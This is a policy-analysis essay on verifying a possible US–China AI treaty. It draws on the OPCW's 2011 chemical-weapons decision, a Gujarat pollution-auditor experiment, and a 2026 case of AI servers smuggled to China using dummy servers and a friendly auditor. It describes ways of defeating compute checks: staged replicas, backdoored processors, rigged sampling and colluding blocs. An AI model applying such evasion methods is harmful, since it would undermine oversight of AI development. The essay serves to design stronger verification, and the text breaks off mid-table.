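The director-general's report is the most valuable item for a third state. If only Washington and Moscow had reported, each might have overlooked the other's delays to protect itself. The OPCW's inspectors gave other states information that depended on neither government.

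### The vote and the objector

The conference passed the decision by 101 votes to 1, according to the OPCW's *Report of the Sixteenth Session of the Conference of the States Parties* (2011). Representatives of 131 members attended, so 29 cast no vote for or against. A week earlier the Executive Council had approved the draft by 39 to 1. The United States, Russia and Libya were among the 39, voting for terms that covered their own lateness. Without their votes the result would still have been 36 to 1, with China, Cuba, India, Pakistan and South Africa in the majority.

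Iran cast the only vote against it in both bodies, and the Arms Control Association reported the conference vote. Iraqi chemical weapons had killed and injured many Iranians in the 1980s, and Iran accused the United States of planning to miss the deadline and keep a stockpile. In *U.S. Exercises the Right of Reply to Iran*, an American delegate called the accusation "patently false" and suggested that the Iranian ambassador was speaking to a domestic audience. The United States also sent the Pentagon official in charge of destroying the stockpile to brief the 2011 conference on its progress.

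Iran had other reasons to object. In June 2010 the United States and Russia both voted for Security Council Resolution 1929, which tightened sanctions on Iran over its nuclear programme. *End of an Era* (Potter and Bidgood, 2021) includes a chapter on this cooperation. Eighteen months after punishing Iran under one treaty, the two countries were asking for patience under another. Iran's own conduct does not make its complaint about this wrong.

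Iran was not the only unhappy country. Its state news agency, IRNA (2011), reported that the Non-Aligned Movement, a group of 120 mostly developing countries, had joined China earlier in 2011 in expressing concern about the American and Russian record. Many of the movement's members nevertheless voted for the compromise. They may have thought that a plan with dates and inspectors was the best they could get, since condemning the two governments would not have sped up the incineration.

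### Does open tolerance do less damage than silence?

Both superpowers eventually destroyed all their declared chemical weapons. Russia finished in September 2017, after planning to finish by December 2015. The United States finished in July 2023, ahead of its September 2023 target. No country has left the convention over the missed deadline or for any other reason.

Carnegie and Carson's two mechanisms help explain why openness was fairly safe. The threat mechanism was weak, because ageing shells due for incineration posed little threat and inspectors could confirm that their number was falling. Pessimism about the rule was a greater danger, because the two strongest military powers had broken a legal deadline without penalty. The conditions attached to the decision made it look less like indifference to the rule.

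The members were lenient in 2011, but in April 2021 they used the convention's sanctions clause for the first time, against Syria and over Russia's objections (The Trench's *Sanctioning Syria* describes the vote). Syria had used chemical weapons, which is much worse than destroying them late, so the difference in treatment does not by itself show favouritism towards great powers.

Tolerating noncompliance on the record seems clearly better than doing so through confidential notes, as happened with radioactive debris in the 1970s. In 1975 a country downwind of a Soviet test could not learn from the US government how often debris had crossed the border, whereas in 2012 any OPCW member could find out how much nerve gas Russia still had, when it expected to finish destroying it, and whether inspectors thought it was on schedule. A member that disliked the arrangement could also vote against it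 and explain why.

The comparison makes openness look a little better than it is, because the United States and Russia could not have hidden these delays from the inspectors who were counting the weapons as workers destroyed them. The two governments also gained little by being late. They asked 130 other countries for more time, which a government breaking a rule to get a secret military advantage would not do.

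The extra reporting also covered only declared weapons. Less than six months after Russia announced that it had finished destroying its declared chemical weapons, Britain accused it of using a nerve agent to poison a former spy in Salisbury. Russia denied this. If Britain was right, Russia had a nerve agent that years of accurate reports on its declared stockpile had not revealed.

### Enforcing, exempting and hiding

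People who complain of superpower collusion may have any of three practices in mind, and a third state needs to respond to each differently.

Under joint enforcement, two rivals make other countries obey a rule. The exposure condition often holds, because both rivals want to stop violations and both have intelligence services looking for them. The enforcement may be selective or unfair, but it can still benefit a country threatened by the violator. India's 1974 nuclear test suggests that the rivals may lose interest in enforcement.

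In self-exemption, the rivals allow themselves to do what other states may not. The Non-Proliferation Treaty did this openly in its text. The 2011 decision was milder because it gave three states more time in practice but no permanent right to keep their weapons. Other countries can read the terms and then demand something in return or refuse to sign.

Concealment, as with the Israeli bomb, removes those options, because other countries cannot bargain over a violation that they do not know about.

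An exemption can make concealment easier because nobody inspects the exempt sites. Joint enforcement can also make it easier, because governments that consult privately about other countries' violations can easily discuss their own there, and each has more to lose from a public quarrel. The Gilpatric committee's report, which advised the president to work with Moscow against the spread of the bomb, was delivered on 21 January 1965, six days after the Soviet explosion that dropped debris on Japan. That same week, the president's officials were deciding how gently to ask Moscow about the debris. A government that needs its rival's help has an obvious reason to be polite, but the records of that episode do not show that the committee's advice affected how officials handled the debris.

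Rivals can still be right to cooperate, but a third state can infer very little about how they will treat each other from their good record of catching other countries. The United States and the Soviet Union were determined to keep the bomb from West Germany in the same years that they kept quiet about their own leaks.

### Fewer nuclear powers, on the superpowers' terms

The best defence of the superpowers is that only nine countries have nuclear weapons today, although many more could have built them. Most people in the countries that did not build them are probably safer as a result, even if they think the treaty is unfair.

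Cooperation also makes sanctions harder to evade. *Prospects and Problems for Reinvigorating Superpower Nuclear Cooperation*, a January 2026 paper from the Quincy Institute, a Washington think tank, celebrates the Cold War record and points out that a country under pressure from several great powers loses access to several sources of materials and several markets at once. The paper also describes what happened when the cooperation broke down. China began calling for relief from sanctions on North Korea in 2018. Russia started buying arms from North Korea and Iran for its war in Ukraine and now opposes American efforts to restrain them. South Korea and Japan, which are within range of North Korea's missiles, are worse off as a result. Julia Macdonald had asked in Maddux and Macdonald's forum whether China would work with the United States as the Soviet Union once did, and over North Korea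 it now mostly does not.

It is less clear how much the cooperation did to limit proliferation. Miller notes that Libya, Pakistan, South Korea and South Africa all started weapons programmes between 1970 and 1976, when the treaty was already in force. He gives more credit to the American sanctions laws that followed. Since the late 1970s no country firmly aligned with the United States has begun a programme, while several others have. Craig, Ruzicka and Egeland argue in *A subtle call to greatness* that having two superpowers gave hold-outs opportunities to escape pressure, and that efforts against proliferation became much stronger after the Cold War, when only one superpower was left. This counts against a theory in which two superpowers have to cooperate. Still, a hold-out would have escaped more easily if Moscow and Washington had been competing to help it.

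States without nuclear weapons have never objected much to the goals of nonproliferation and disarmament, which *The Nonproliferation Complex* (2013) describes as almost unchallenged for more than four decades. They object to who wrote the rules and who escapes them. The Quincy Institute urges the three great powers to revive the system partly because it "has safeguarded the superpowers' dominance for decades". Indonesia or Brazil could see that dominance as a reason to want a different system.

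These governments did have some influence. During the negotiations they won a promise of disarmament talks and a 25-year limit on the treaty's first term, after which they could reconsider. India, Pakistan and Israel declined to join. But an amendment needs the approval of every recognised nuclear power, and in 1995 the members extended the treaty indefinitely, so the smaller states can no longer threaten to let it expire. Countries that signed a US–China agreement on AI could have similarly little leverage afterwards.

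The Chemical Weapons Convention gave its smaller members a stronger position than the Non-Proliferation Treaty gives non-nuclear states. Iran lost the 2011 vote by a hundred votes, but it was arguing about tonnages that international inspectors had checked inside American and Russian facilities. A non-nuclear state that suspects one of the five nuclear powers of breaking its promises under that treaty has no comparable inspectors to ask.

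## Auditors and suppliers chosen by the party being checked

Russia and the United States could not replace the inspectors who counted their remaining nerve gas, but companies commonly hire and pay the firms that check their accounts, food safety and pollution controls. An AI treaty could end up with the same arrangement if each host chose a neutral vendor to supply its sensors or audit its data centres.

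The superpowers kept quiet about radioactive leaks from each other's nuclear tests partly because their own tests leaked. A vendor has no violation of its own to hide, but it has a reason to keep quiet about a customer's violations, since reporting them could lose it the customer.

### Leniency without a bribe

Suppose a vendor earns $1 million a year in profit from a host, expects to keep the contract for five more years, and then finds a violation. If it reports the violation, the host hires someone else and the vendor loses $5 million. If it says nothing, there is a 10% chance that someone discovers the false report, which would cost the vendor $20 million in penalties and lost business. The expected loss from silence is $2 million, so the vendor says nothing. It has this incentive even if the host never offers a bribe or mentions the contract.

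The vendor stays silent when

value of future business from the host > chance of discovery × cost of discovery

With these numbers, the vendor does better by reporting honestly only if the chance of discovery is above 25%. If someone other than the host assigned the vendor, and the host could not dismiss it, the vendor's future business would no longer depend on what it reported, and even a small chance of discovery would be enough to make honesty the better choice.

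The vendor, for example a company that makes power sensors, also suffers almost none of the harm when its customer trains a forbidden model. The risk falls on other countries, much as people downstream suffer when an auditor passes a polluting factory.

The host's freedom to choose matters even if no vendor changes its behaviour. If each of ten firms independently has a 10% chance of being lenient, a host that is assigned a firm at random gets a lenient one 10% of the time. A host that can tell which firms are lenient, and can pick any of the ten, gets one whenever at least one exists, which is 1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 65% of the time. A host that selects its own vendor can therefore raise *c*, the chance in the earlier two-layer model that the holders would tolerate a violation.

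If hosts hire the vendors, a reputation for leniency may be the most profitable kind, so concern for reputation may not keep vendors honest. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) cites a comparison of two credit-rating agencies, one that charged the companies it rated and one that charged investors. Their ratings of the same companies differed more when the first agency plausibly had more business at stake. The paper also cites research suggesting that auditors who are deeply involved in a client's interests find it psychologically impossible to stay impartial, so some may not know they are being lenient.

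### Pollution audits in Gujarat

Duflo and colleagues tested what happens when the auditor no longer depends on the client in Gujarat, an industrial state in western India with three of the country's five most polluted rivers. Government inspections had failed to control pollution there, so in 1996 the state's High Court ordered plants with a high potential to pollute to submit annual audits. Each plant hired and paid its own auditor, who visited for about a day in each of three seasons and sent the results to the plant and the regulator, the Gujarat Pollution Control Board.

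The court had foreseen the conflict of interest. Auditors needed scientific qualifications and had to renew their certification every two years. No team could audit more than 15 plants a year, and no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row. The regulator could revoke an auditor's certification for an inaccurate report, and could close a plant that failed to submit one.

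The audits worked badly, and both the regulator and industry knew it. Plants in the study that reported paying for an audit paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) on average, but doing the work properly at a typical textile factory cost about 40,000, so auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements they reported. The regulator thought the reports were useless for enforcement and gave them little more than a formal review. Industry then sued to abolish the audits, arguing that the regulator never followed up on them, but lost the case.

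The three-year limit matches one of Tirole's remedies for collusion, which was to keep relationships short. But in Gujarat, an auditor who had to leave one plant could still use a reputation for leniency to get hired by another.

### The experiment

Duflo and colleagues worked with the regulator to change the rules for about half of the 473 eligible plants around Gujarat's two largest cities, Ahmedabad and Surat. A lottery decided which plants got the new rules, so the two groups should have been similar at the start. The experiment covered the audits for 2009 and 2010.

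| | Old rules (240 plants) | New rules (233 plants) |
|---|---|---|
| Who chose the auditor | The plant | The researchers, at random |
| Who paid | The plant, at a price it negotiated | A central pool, at a fixed 45,000 rupees in the first year |
| Repeat measurements | None that auditors knew to expect | A 20% chance for each reading, without warning |
| Pay for accuracy | None | 35,000 to 52,500 rupees, in the second year only |

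Staff from independent engineering colleges repeated the measurements, testing for the same pollutants in the same places, typically ten days after the auditor's visit. The colleges held a different class of certificate and could not audit these plants, so they could not win audit work by pleasing the plants' owners.

In the second year, the half of the auditors whose readings best matched the colleges' repeat measurements earned 52,500 rupees per audit. The next quarter earned 40,000 and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000, which kept the average at 45,000. Because the bonus depended on matching the repeat measurements, auditors could not earn more by inventing violations.

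Near the end of the second year, the researchers also sent the colleges to a sample of plants under the old rules, without warning the auditors or giving the results to the regulator. This let them compare what the auditors reported with what was coming out of the chimneys and pipes.

The legal limit for particulates, the fine dust and soot from boilers, was 150 milligrams per cubic metre. Auditors under the old rules reported that 93% of plants met it, with 73% of plants at between 75% and 100% of the limit. The colleges found only 19% of plants in that range and 59% above the limit. Across all the pollutants, 29% of auditors' readings falsely showed compliance.

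Some of the false readings made clean plants look dirtier than they were. Measuring air pollution costs money, and an auditor could save it by writing down a number slightly below the limit instead of measuring. The auditors were therefore offering low prices as well as lenient readings. An AI treaty could have the same problem with a vendor that skips difficult tests to keep its price down, even if the host has nothing to hide.

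Under the new rules, false reports of compliance fell by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. But auditors still placed 39% of plants just under the particulate limit, while the colleges found 14% there.

About six months after the last audits, plants under the new rules were also polluting less, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations. (A standard deviation measures how widely readings vary between plants.) Most of the reduction was in water pollution, and the fall in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance.

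The worst polluters made the largest cuts, and the share of readings within the legal limits barely rose. Duflo and colleagues think this is because the regulator saved its harshest penalties for extreme violations, so a plant slightly over the limit had little to fear from an honest report. The average improvement also depends on a few very dirty plants under the old rules. Capping the highest 1% of readings reduces it to 0.11, although the researchers give good reasons for thinking those readings were genuine.

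### The same auditors under both sets of rules

The new rules might have worked simply by attracting better auditors. If so, a treaty could solve the problem by finding an honest firm and letting the host hire it.

The choice of firms does not explain the result. Some firms worked under both sets of rules at once, nine in the first year and fifteen in the second, so Duflo and colleagues could compare each firm with itself. A firm could be assigned to one plant by lottery while another plant paid it directly. In this comparison, a firm's readings were 18 percentage points less likely to show compliance at plants under the new rules. The difference across all firms was 15 points.

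This also makes it unlikely that better equipment, stricter principles or extra income from the new scheme explains the result, because a firm with any of these could have measured properly at both plants.

The most direct test provides weaker evidence. It compares each firm's readings with the colleges' repeat measurements, which were far fewer. When the researchers limited the test to differences within the same firm, the effect was smaller and could plausibly have been due to chance.

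Still, the auditors in Gujarat were already certified and qualified, and many could evidently produce honest reports when the terms of their work encouraged it. A government choosing a vendor for its record of honest work should therefore ask who paid for that work.

### Four changes at once

The experiment cannot show which of its four changes mattered most, because every plant under the new rules got all four. There were too few plants to test each change separately.

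Duflo and colleagues also doubted that some of the parts would work alone. Side payments can easily undermine a higher fee if nobody repeats the measurements. Repeat measurements are a weak deterrent if the plant still chooses the auditor, because a reputation for leniency remains valuable. An auditor assigned by lottery may still make up the numbers if the fee doesn't cover the cost of measuring.

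There are some hints about the separate effects. Reported pollution fell during the first year, then jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations at the start of the second, when pay for accuracy began. This suggests that the bonus made auditors more honest, but something else could have changed at the same time. Auditors under the old rules also became more accurate soon after a college rechecked one of their plants, which suggests that fear of discovery had its own effect.

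Treaty negotiators will probably accept some parts of the package much more readily than others. A fixed fee from a common fund, for example, takes almost no control away from the host. But the experiment provides no evidence that a fixed fee would work if the host could still choose the vendor.

### Dummy servers in a rented warehouse

One criminal case concerns inspections of AI hardware. Since October 2022, the United States has required a licence to export advanced AI chips, or servers containing them, to China. On 19 March 2026, prosecutors in New York unsealed an indictment accusing three men of evading this requirement and deceiving the people who checked the buyer.

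The men were Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, a co-founder, director and senior vice president of an American server manufacturer; Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang, a manager in its Taiwan office; and Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun, an outside broker. The indictment does not name the manufacturer, but Supermicro confirmed that the three were associated with it and said their alleged conduct broke company policy.

According to the Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*, Liaw and Chang told executives at a Southeast Asian company to order servers as if for its own use. The servers went through Taiwan to Southeast Asia, where a logistics firm repacked them in unmarked boxes and sent them to China. The buyer ordered about $2.5 billion of servers between 2024 and 2025. At least $510 million worth went to China in roughly three weeks in spring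 2025.

These are allegations, and only some of them have since led to a conviction.

| Person or company | Position in October 2026 |
|---|---|
| Sun | Pleaded guilty to four counts, including conspiracies to violate export controls and obstruct justice |
| Liaw | Pleaded not guilty |
| Chang | Had not appeared in court |
| Supermicro | Not a defendant; says its current senior leaders did not know about the scheme |

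Sun pleaded guilty in a deal with prosecutors and will be sentenced in September 2027 (Constantin 2026, *Super Micro case 'fixer' pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China*). His plea establishes his own guilt on those counts but does not prove what prosecutors say about Liaw or Chang.

### Who checked the buyer, and what they saw

The manufacturer's own compliance team was responsible for making sure the servers stayed with the buyer. As the buyer's orders grew, the team put shipments on hold and began audits, according to *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026), a summary of the indictment. Liaw and Chang allegedly worked to get the holds lifted. Prosecutors say Chang also helped the buyer's executives control access during audits, arranged for a "friendly" auditor, and helped produce false leases showing that the buyer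 had enough data-centre space for its purchases.

If the allegations are true, the people who wanted the sale helped choose both the buyer and the auditor. They didn't need to pay each other for silence, because they all gained from the sale. The favours in the indictment are small next to $2.5 billion. According to KEYT's report on the indictment, one auditor was "off-site enjoying entertainment paid for" by the buyer when the audit should have been happening, and Sun supplied photographs and videos of the servers instead. This resembles the collusion Tirole described, in which favours replace cash.

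The defendants allegedly set up thousands of "dummy" servers, convincing physical replicas that did not work, for an audit by the manufacturer in August 2025. The operation had its own team on site, with meals and vans, according to *Supermicro launches internal probe after cofounder's arrest* (Gerut, 2026).

Some of the same replicas were used again in December for an inspection by the US Department of Commerce. Prosecutors say that Sun and another broker used a hair dryer to move labels and serial-number stickers onto the replicas and their boxes. AsiaOne's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026) reports that the indictment also accuses Sun of making false statements to a Commerce officer during the inspection. The Justice Department describes the staging as an attempt to pass the inspection, but does not say whether the officer was deceived.

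The Commerce officer worked for the government whose rules were at stake and had a strong motive to report missing servers. But that motive is only one part of the exposure condition, and an inspector who sees the right number of boxes with the right serial numbers may have nothing to report. The conspirators also had time to prepare, whereas in Gujarat the colleges arrived without warning.

Running a program on the servers would also have helped, because a replica can carry a serial number but can't compute. If every server in a warehouse is a dummy, an inspector needs to switch on only one. If the host has sold 5% of its servers and replaced them with dummies, testing 20 at random misses all the dummies 0.95²⁰ = 36% of the time, and testing 100 misses them less than 1% of the time. This test works only if the inspector picks the servers and stays to watch, which a friendly auditor might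 not do.

### How the scheme came to light

The Justice Department credits the investigation to the FBI and the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department agency that enforces export controls. In its announcement, the department includes surveillance camera images that prosecutors say show Sun and the other broker preparing the dummies, but it does not explain what first made investigators suspicious. The case is therefore not proof that either the audits or the government inspection caught the diversion.

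Fortune (2026) quoted the view that the compliance function had "apparently" not detected the scheme. That may be a little harsh, since the compliance team was suspicious enough to stop shipments. According to prosecutors, the team's greater weakness was that more powerful colleagues could get the shipments moving again.

Supermicro's chief executive says the company was itself a victim. Even if he is right, the case is relevant to a treaty, because a vendor can sincerely want honest checks while a few of its managers do not. Negotiators who vet a vendor's ownership and nationality could miss such managers. The managers who bring in the most business may have the most influence over a difficult inspection and the strongest reason to use that influence.

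### Reviews that the company commissioned

Supermicro had already faced questions about its controls. Its financial auditor, Ernst & Young, resigned during an audit in October 2024, saying it could "no longer rely on management's and the Audit Committee's representations". Within weeks the company hired another auditor, BDO (Gerut 2026, *Supermicro's cofounder was just arrested for allegedly smuggling $2.5 billion in GPUs*).

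The resignation is good evidence that a paying client doesn't always get what it wants. A large auditor has many other clients and may value its reputation more than any one contract. But the company soon had another auditor.

The board also asked one of its directors to investigate, with help from outside lawyers and accountants. She reviewed 11 export transactions and, Gerut reports, saw no evidence that anyone at the company had tried to evade export controls. Prosecutors date the start of the alleged conspiracy to about October 2023, so it would have been under way by the time of her review.

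The review may have been honest, but eleven transactions are a small sample, and the company's disclosures about it did not mention China. The director also found lapses elsewhere and recommended replacing the chief financial officer, who was still in his job in April 2026. Even when the reviewer is independent, a company that commissions a review can influence its scope and decide what to do about the findings. After the arrests, Supermicro's board opened another investigation, again with advisers it had hired.

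### Other smuggling cases

Smugglers do not always need a friendly auditor. Alan Hao Hsu and his Texas-linked company, Hao Global, pleaded guilty in October 2025 to smuggling and unlawful exports, according to the Department of Justice. In March 2026, prosecutors accused two Americans and a Hong Kong national of conspiring to send servers to China through a company in Thailand. Nvidia, which makes the chips, told CRN that the would-be smugglers had failed its checks and got no chips from it (*US Indicts Three In Second Nvidia AI Chip Smuggling Case*).

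If Nvidia's account is correct, a supplier's checks can stop a suspicious buyer even though the supplier would profit from the sale. An American company has a reason to stop such buyers, because it risks prosecution under export law if it knowingly helps a smuggler. A vendor working for a government would often face the opposite pressure.

### What changes when the client is a government

The basic lesson from Gujarat should apply to a treaty, because a host country that selects and pays its vendor can reward leniency, just as a textile factory can. Duflo and colleagues caution that their results may not hold for other industries or countries, and a state differs from a factory in ways that mostly make the problem worse.

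A government can threaten to take its business elsewhere, as a factory can, but it can also cancel a vendor's licences, refuse visas to its engineers, or shut it out of a market worth far more than the verification contract. Suppose the vendor in the first example makes $50 million a year from other sales in the host country. Those sales are worth more than the $20 million it would lose if somebody exposed its false report, so it might give in even if discovery were certain. Paying the vendor from a central pool would protect its fee but not its other sales. The same would be true of a vendor that ran a neutral data centre for both sides.

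A vendor with no sales in the host country is harder to threaten, but its home government may still depend on the host for trade or military protection. The host can complain to that government, which can press the vendor to be more cooperative. Being based in a small neutral country is therefore not enough to make a vendor independent.

Repeat measurements are also less likely to catch a single violation. In Gujarat, the colleges had a 20% chance of rechecking any given reading, so an auditor who falsified one reading at each of ten plants had about an 89% chance that they would recheck at least one of them (1 − 0.8¹⁰ = 0.89). At the same rate, a vendor that lies only once, about one forbidden training run, would have an 80% chance of escaping a recheck. A treaty would need to recheck a much larger share of the most important reports.

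Rechecking also requires evidence that is still there to check. A factory's waste water is usually much the same ten days later, but a training run may have finished and left no visible trace. The vendor would have to keep samples of network traffic or sensor readings for another party to test, without being able to alter them.

The largest difference is that a treaty between the United States and China would have no regulator. The Gujarat Pollution Control Board could order plants to accept an auditor they had not chosen. It also had a record of punishing them. In the year before the experiment, about one plant in ten had its water or electricity cut off at least once. Plants cleaned up because they expected honest reports to have consequences. The United States and China would have to consent to any similar system, and either could later refuse to admit an auditor or stop paying into the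 common fund.

National enforcement also stops at the border. American agents could arrest Liaw and Sun in California, but almost seven months after the indictment Chang had still not appeared in court. The agents would have had no one to arrest if the host government itself had arranged the dummy servers.

The rival state could do part of the regulator's job by repeating a random share of the vendor's measurements. It would have a stronger motive to do this than the engineering colleges did, unless it was breaking the same rule itself. If it was, the vendor's supposed neutrality would make a false report more convincing to everyone else.

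## AI hardware built by two blocs, and the US–China talks

A rival that rechecks a vendor's measurements still has to decide whether to report what it finds. Some hardware proposals would automate part of that decision by putting components from both sides into one device that locks if the components disagree. These designs rely on rivalry more than any other verification method does, and none is ready. Even the security features already inside AI chips need more research before governments could depend on them, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026).

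### Two processors that have to agree

Rivals could try to agree on one open design for FlexHEGs, the secure processors that sit beside AI chips, and let everyone's experts review it. Aarne and Petrie think this may work for the software and the processor's logic, but a suspicious government might still fear a weakness too subtle for reviewers to spot. They mention speculation that the US National Security Agency planted such weaknesses in two American encryption standards.

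One proposal for states that can't collaborate is a device with two processors. Each bloc designs and manufactures one of them, to the same specification. Both processors receive the same data and compute answers separately, and the device locks unless the answers match.

Suppose a treaty limits the size of training runs, and a company in bloc B starts one that is twice the limit. B has put a backdoor in its processor, so that processor reports that the run is within the limit, while A's reports that it is over. The device locks, even if nobody in A's government knows about the run or wants a quarrel over it.

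This is better than giving one state the sensors and the other the chips that read them, because under that arrangement both could cheat simply by not looking. Here a forbidden run can continue only if both processors give the same false answer at the same moment. Engineers in both blocs would have to agree beforehand on what triggers the false answer, and such an explicit plot involves more people and leaves more evidence than tacit tolerance would.

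The two governments could also cheat without a backdoor if they could change the rules. In Aarne and Petrie's basic arrangement for devices that enforce rules, new rules take effect only if every "approver" signs them, and the approvers would probably be major states or blocs. If A and B are the only approvers, they can sign a permissive version for their own data centres and leave everyone else with the strict one. Both processors would apply the permissive rules correctly, and their answers would match.

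Requiring the processors' answers to match also lets each bloc sabotage the other's chips, because A can lock B's chips by making A's processor give wrong answers. Aarne and Petrie warn of a similar danger if one bloc makes the only processor for the other's chips, and adding a second processor does not remove it. B could retaliate against A's chips, but a third country that bought the devices would have no way to retaliate.

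The extra processor might be fairly cheap. Aarne and Petrie imagine the security hardware rising from 5% to 10% of the AI chip's cost, which would add $1,500 to a $30,000 chip. They say that countries outside both blocs could trust the device too, "as long as they trust the blocs not to collude", a condition that matters more to those countries than anything else in the design.

### Enclosures from both sides

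Some part of the device has to compare the two answers, and anyone who rewired that part could make it ignore a mismatch. Aarne and Petrie would therefore protect it with several nested enclosures, each from a different bloc. A company in B might get through B's enclosure with its government's help, but would still have to get through A's.

Alternatively, A could build the enclosures for B's chips while B builds those for A's. Each bloc would then want to make its enclosures as strong as possible, because they hold a rival's chips. This saves the cost of a second enclosure, but a cheater would need to corrupt only one manufacturer. A company in B could bribe the manufacturer in A, or B's government could threaten the manufacturer's other sales in B.

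An enclosure that disables the chip when someone opens it does not depend on anyone's willingness to report. But Aarne and Petrie do not expect perfect enclosures at first, so inspectors would have to visit data centres and check randomly chosen devices for tampering. A's inspectors might then find opened enclosures in B and keep quiet because B's inspectors had found some in A.

Missing chips create the same opportunity. A government could claim to have lost a few thousand chips in transit and then install them in a secret data centre. Aarne and Petrie suggest making chips depend on a licence that someone has to renew regularly, so that missing chips stop working. A rival that had kept to the treaty would presumably insist on this, but one that had falsely reported chips of its own as lost might accept the explanation.

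### One device in a thousand

A good design helps only if the factory builds it. Aarne and Petrie would lock the manufacturing machines to the approved design, so that any change needed permission from an international body. Cameras would monitor each factory, and each major bloc would keep someone on site. The finished processors would go to randomly chosen testing centres that the manufacturer did not run. Customers would receive a random mixture of devices, so that nobody could arrange to buy a faulty batch.

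Testers would examine a small random sample, perhaps 1 device in 1,000, much more thoroughly. They would feed these devices unusual inputs, try to break into them, and image the chips to compare them with the design. Imaging can be slow because a modern chip may have up to 100 layers. Baker and colleagues point out that testers could speed this up by stripping many copies of a chip at the same time, each down to a different layer, though this would destroy more chips and cost more.

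If a manufacturer slips *n* bad devices into production, the chance that at least one of them ends up in the sample is

1 − 0.999ⁿ

Aarne and Petrie calculate that the check has a 63% chance of finding at least one bad device if there are 1,000 of them. The chance is more than 99.99% for 10,000 bad devices and 9.5% for 100. The check is therefore good at catching preparations for a large forbidden training run, which needs thousands of chips, but almost useless against the theft of a powerful model, for which Aarne and Petrie think one compromised device may be enough. These figures assume that the tests detect every bad device in the sample. If they detect only half, the chance for 1,000 bad devices falls from 63% to 39%.

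All of this depends on an honest sample. If A and B control the sampling and both want the bad devices to pass, they can leave those devices out of the sample, and the chance of detection is zero. Testing 1 device in 100 would raise the chance of catching a single dishonest bloc with 1,000 bad devices from 63% to more than 99.99%, but it would not help catch two blocs acting together.

A third state could stop A and B from choosing convenient devices to test, without owning any special equipment. It could join them in a cryptographic method that lets parties who distrust each other make a random choice together. Each party picks a secret number and commits to it in a form that it cannot later change. They reveal the numbers only after everyone has committed, and the total determines the choice, which is random if even one party picked at random. But the third state would also need a complete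 list of devices to choose from, and someone it trusted at the tests, because A and B could otherwise find a backdoor and record the device as clean.

Aarne and Petrie would also let independent security researchers obtain random devices and check them. But if A and B controlled distribution, they could keep the compromised devices in their own data centres, and a researcher in Brazil could take apart a hundred others without finding anything wrong.

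### A model with one cheat at a time

Aarne and Petrie's model of two blocs, which gave the 74% threshold for cheating, does not allow both to cheat secretly at once. One bloc defects first, and the agreement ends when the other finds out. Aarne and Petrie acknowledge that real violations vary in seriousness and that agreements need not collapse over each one, but they doubt that a more realistic treatment would overturn their main findings.

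Adding secret cheating by both sides could change the result considerably. Suppose the values stay at 1 for continued cooperation and 1.5 for winning the race, with a 10% chance of catastrophe. If one bloc exposes the other and each then has an even chance of winning, the open race is worth 1.5 × 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.675 to each.

Now suppose both secretly run forbidden projects of about the same size. The balance of power stays the same, each gains 0.1 from its new models, and the projects carry the same 10% risk of catastrophe as an open race. Mutual cheating is then worth 1.1 × 0.9 = 0.99 to each.

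That is slightly less than the 1 each would get if neither cheated. But a bloc that is already cheating, and knows that its rival is too, keeps quiet because 0.99 is better than the 0.675 it would get from an open race. Both could stop, but neither could easily ask the other to stop without revealing what it knew. If the secret projects carry a 5% risk instead of 10%, mutual cheating is worth 1.045, and both prefer it to keeping the treaty.

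The extra gain of 0.1 is invented, and the two projects might not stay level for long. Still, the example shows that fear of an open race, which discourages the first violation in Aarne and Petrie's model, can also discourage a bloc from exposing violations once both blocs are cheating.

Aarne and Petrie expect national intelligence agencies to look for violations and "likely report them to the international body", as they say happens with nuclear weapons technology. That seems optimistic given what Washington did with its evidence about Israel and Pakistan. *How to Catch a GPU* ends its analysis at detection and does not specify what should follow.

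### Mixed suppliers and a neutral data centre

A state that checks its rival also needs trustworthy chips of its own, for example to re-run parts of the rival's declared training. Baker and colleagues suggest that it buy them from suppliers it trusts, or run the same calculation on devices from several suppliers. If a backdoor changes the result on one device, the results will differ. A mismatch between two devices shows only that at least one is wrong, so the checker needs a third to see which one disagrees with the others.

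Chips from different makers round numbers slightly differently, so the checker may have to accept results that almost match, and a careful attacker could hide a small change within that margin. The suppliers must also be independent. Three brands that use the same security component may share a backdoor, and three companies under the same government may all receive the same order. The method is stronger against a host that corrupts a vendor, because the checking state chooses the suppliers and the host would have to corrupt all of them to avoid a mismatch.

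Re-running the work also requires a data centre that both sides trust, because the host needs to know that its models will not leak and the checker needs to know that the results are real. Scher and Thiergart suggest the parties might build one in a neutral country, but they worry about backdoors in the equipment and call mutually trusted computing "a tall order".

Baker and colleagues describe how two hostile states might share such a site. The checking state supplies and operates the chips. The host state controls the room, blocks radio signals with a metal cage, and searches the staff as they leave, so that only the agreed results get out.

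A neutral location makes it harder for either government to seize the building, but who staffs it matters more. If A and B supply all the equipment and staff, the neutral country provides little more than the building. A and B could agree to re-run only the harmless parts of each other's training, and the neutral country would have no way of knowing. If its own engineers ran the site, they might notice, but their government, like any neutral vendor's, may depend on both sides for trade.

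A newer design does not need a processor that both sides trust. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026) proposes putting a device on every cable that connects a data centre to the outside world. The device computes a "hash" of the traffic, a short fingerprint that in practice matches only the original data, and sends it to the checker. An optical splitter gives the host a copy of the light signal carrying the hashes, so the host can confirm that nothing else is leaking out. The host keeps the original data, and the checker can later demand any piece of it for examination in a secure facility.

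They calculate that 3,200 random demands would give a 96% chance of catching a host that had misreported one record in 1,000. The device is meant to stop a host from getting the results of secret work out of the building, not to detect the work directly.

This assumes that the checker actually demands records. If A and B never ask each other for them, the hashes prove nothing, though they would still commit each host to one account of its past activity. A splitter with a third output could give a third state its own copies of the hashes, which might let a later inspector uncover years of tolerated cheating. The inspector would also need the original data, so the treaty would have to require hosts to keep it.

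### How the designs cope with three threats

| Design | One bloc cheats | Both blocs cheat | A host and its vendor collude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two matched processors | Holds, because the device locks | Fails if the blocs coordinate false answers or sign looser rules | Holds if the vendor made only one processor and cannot alter the comparison |
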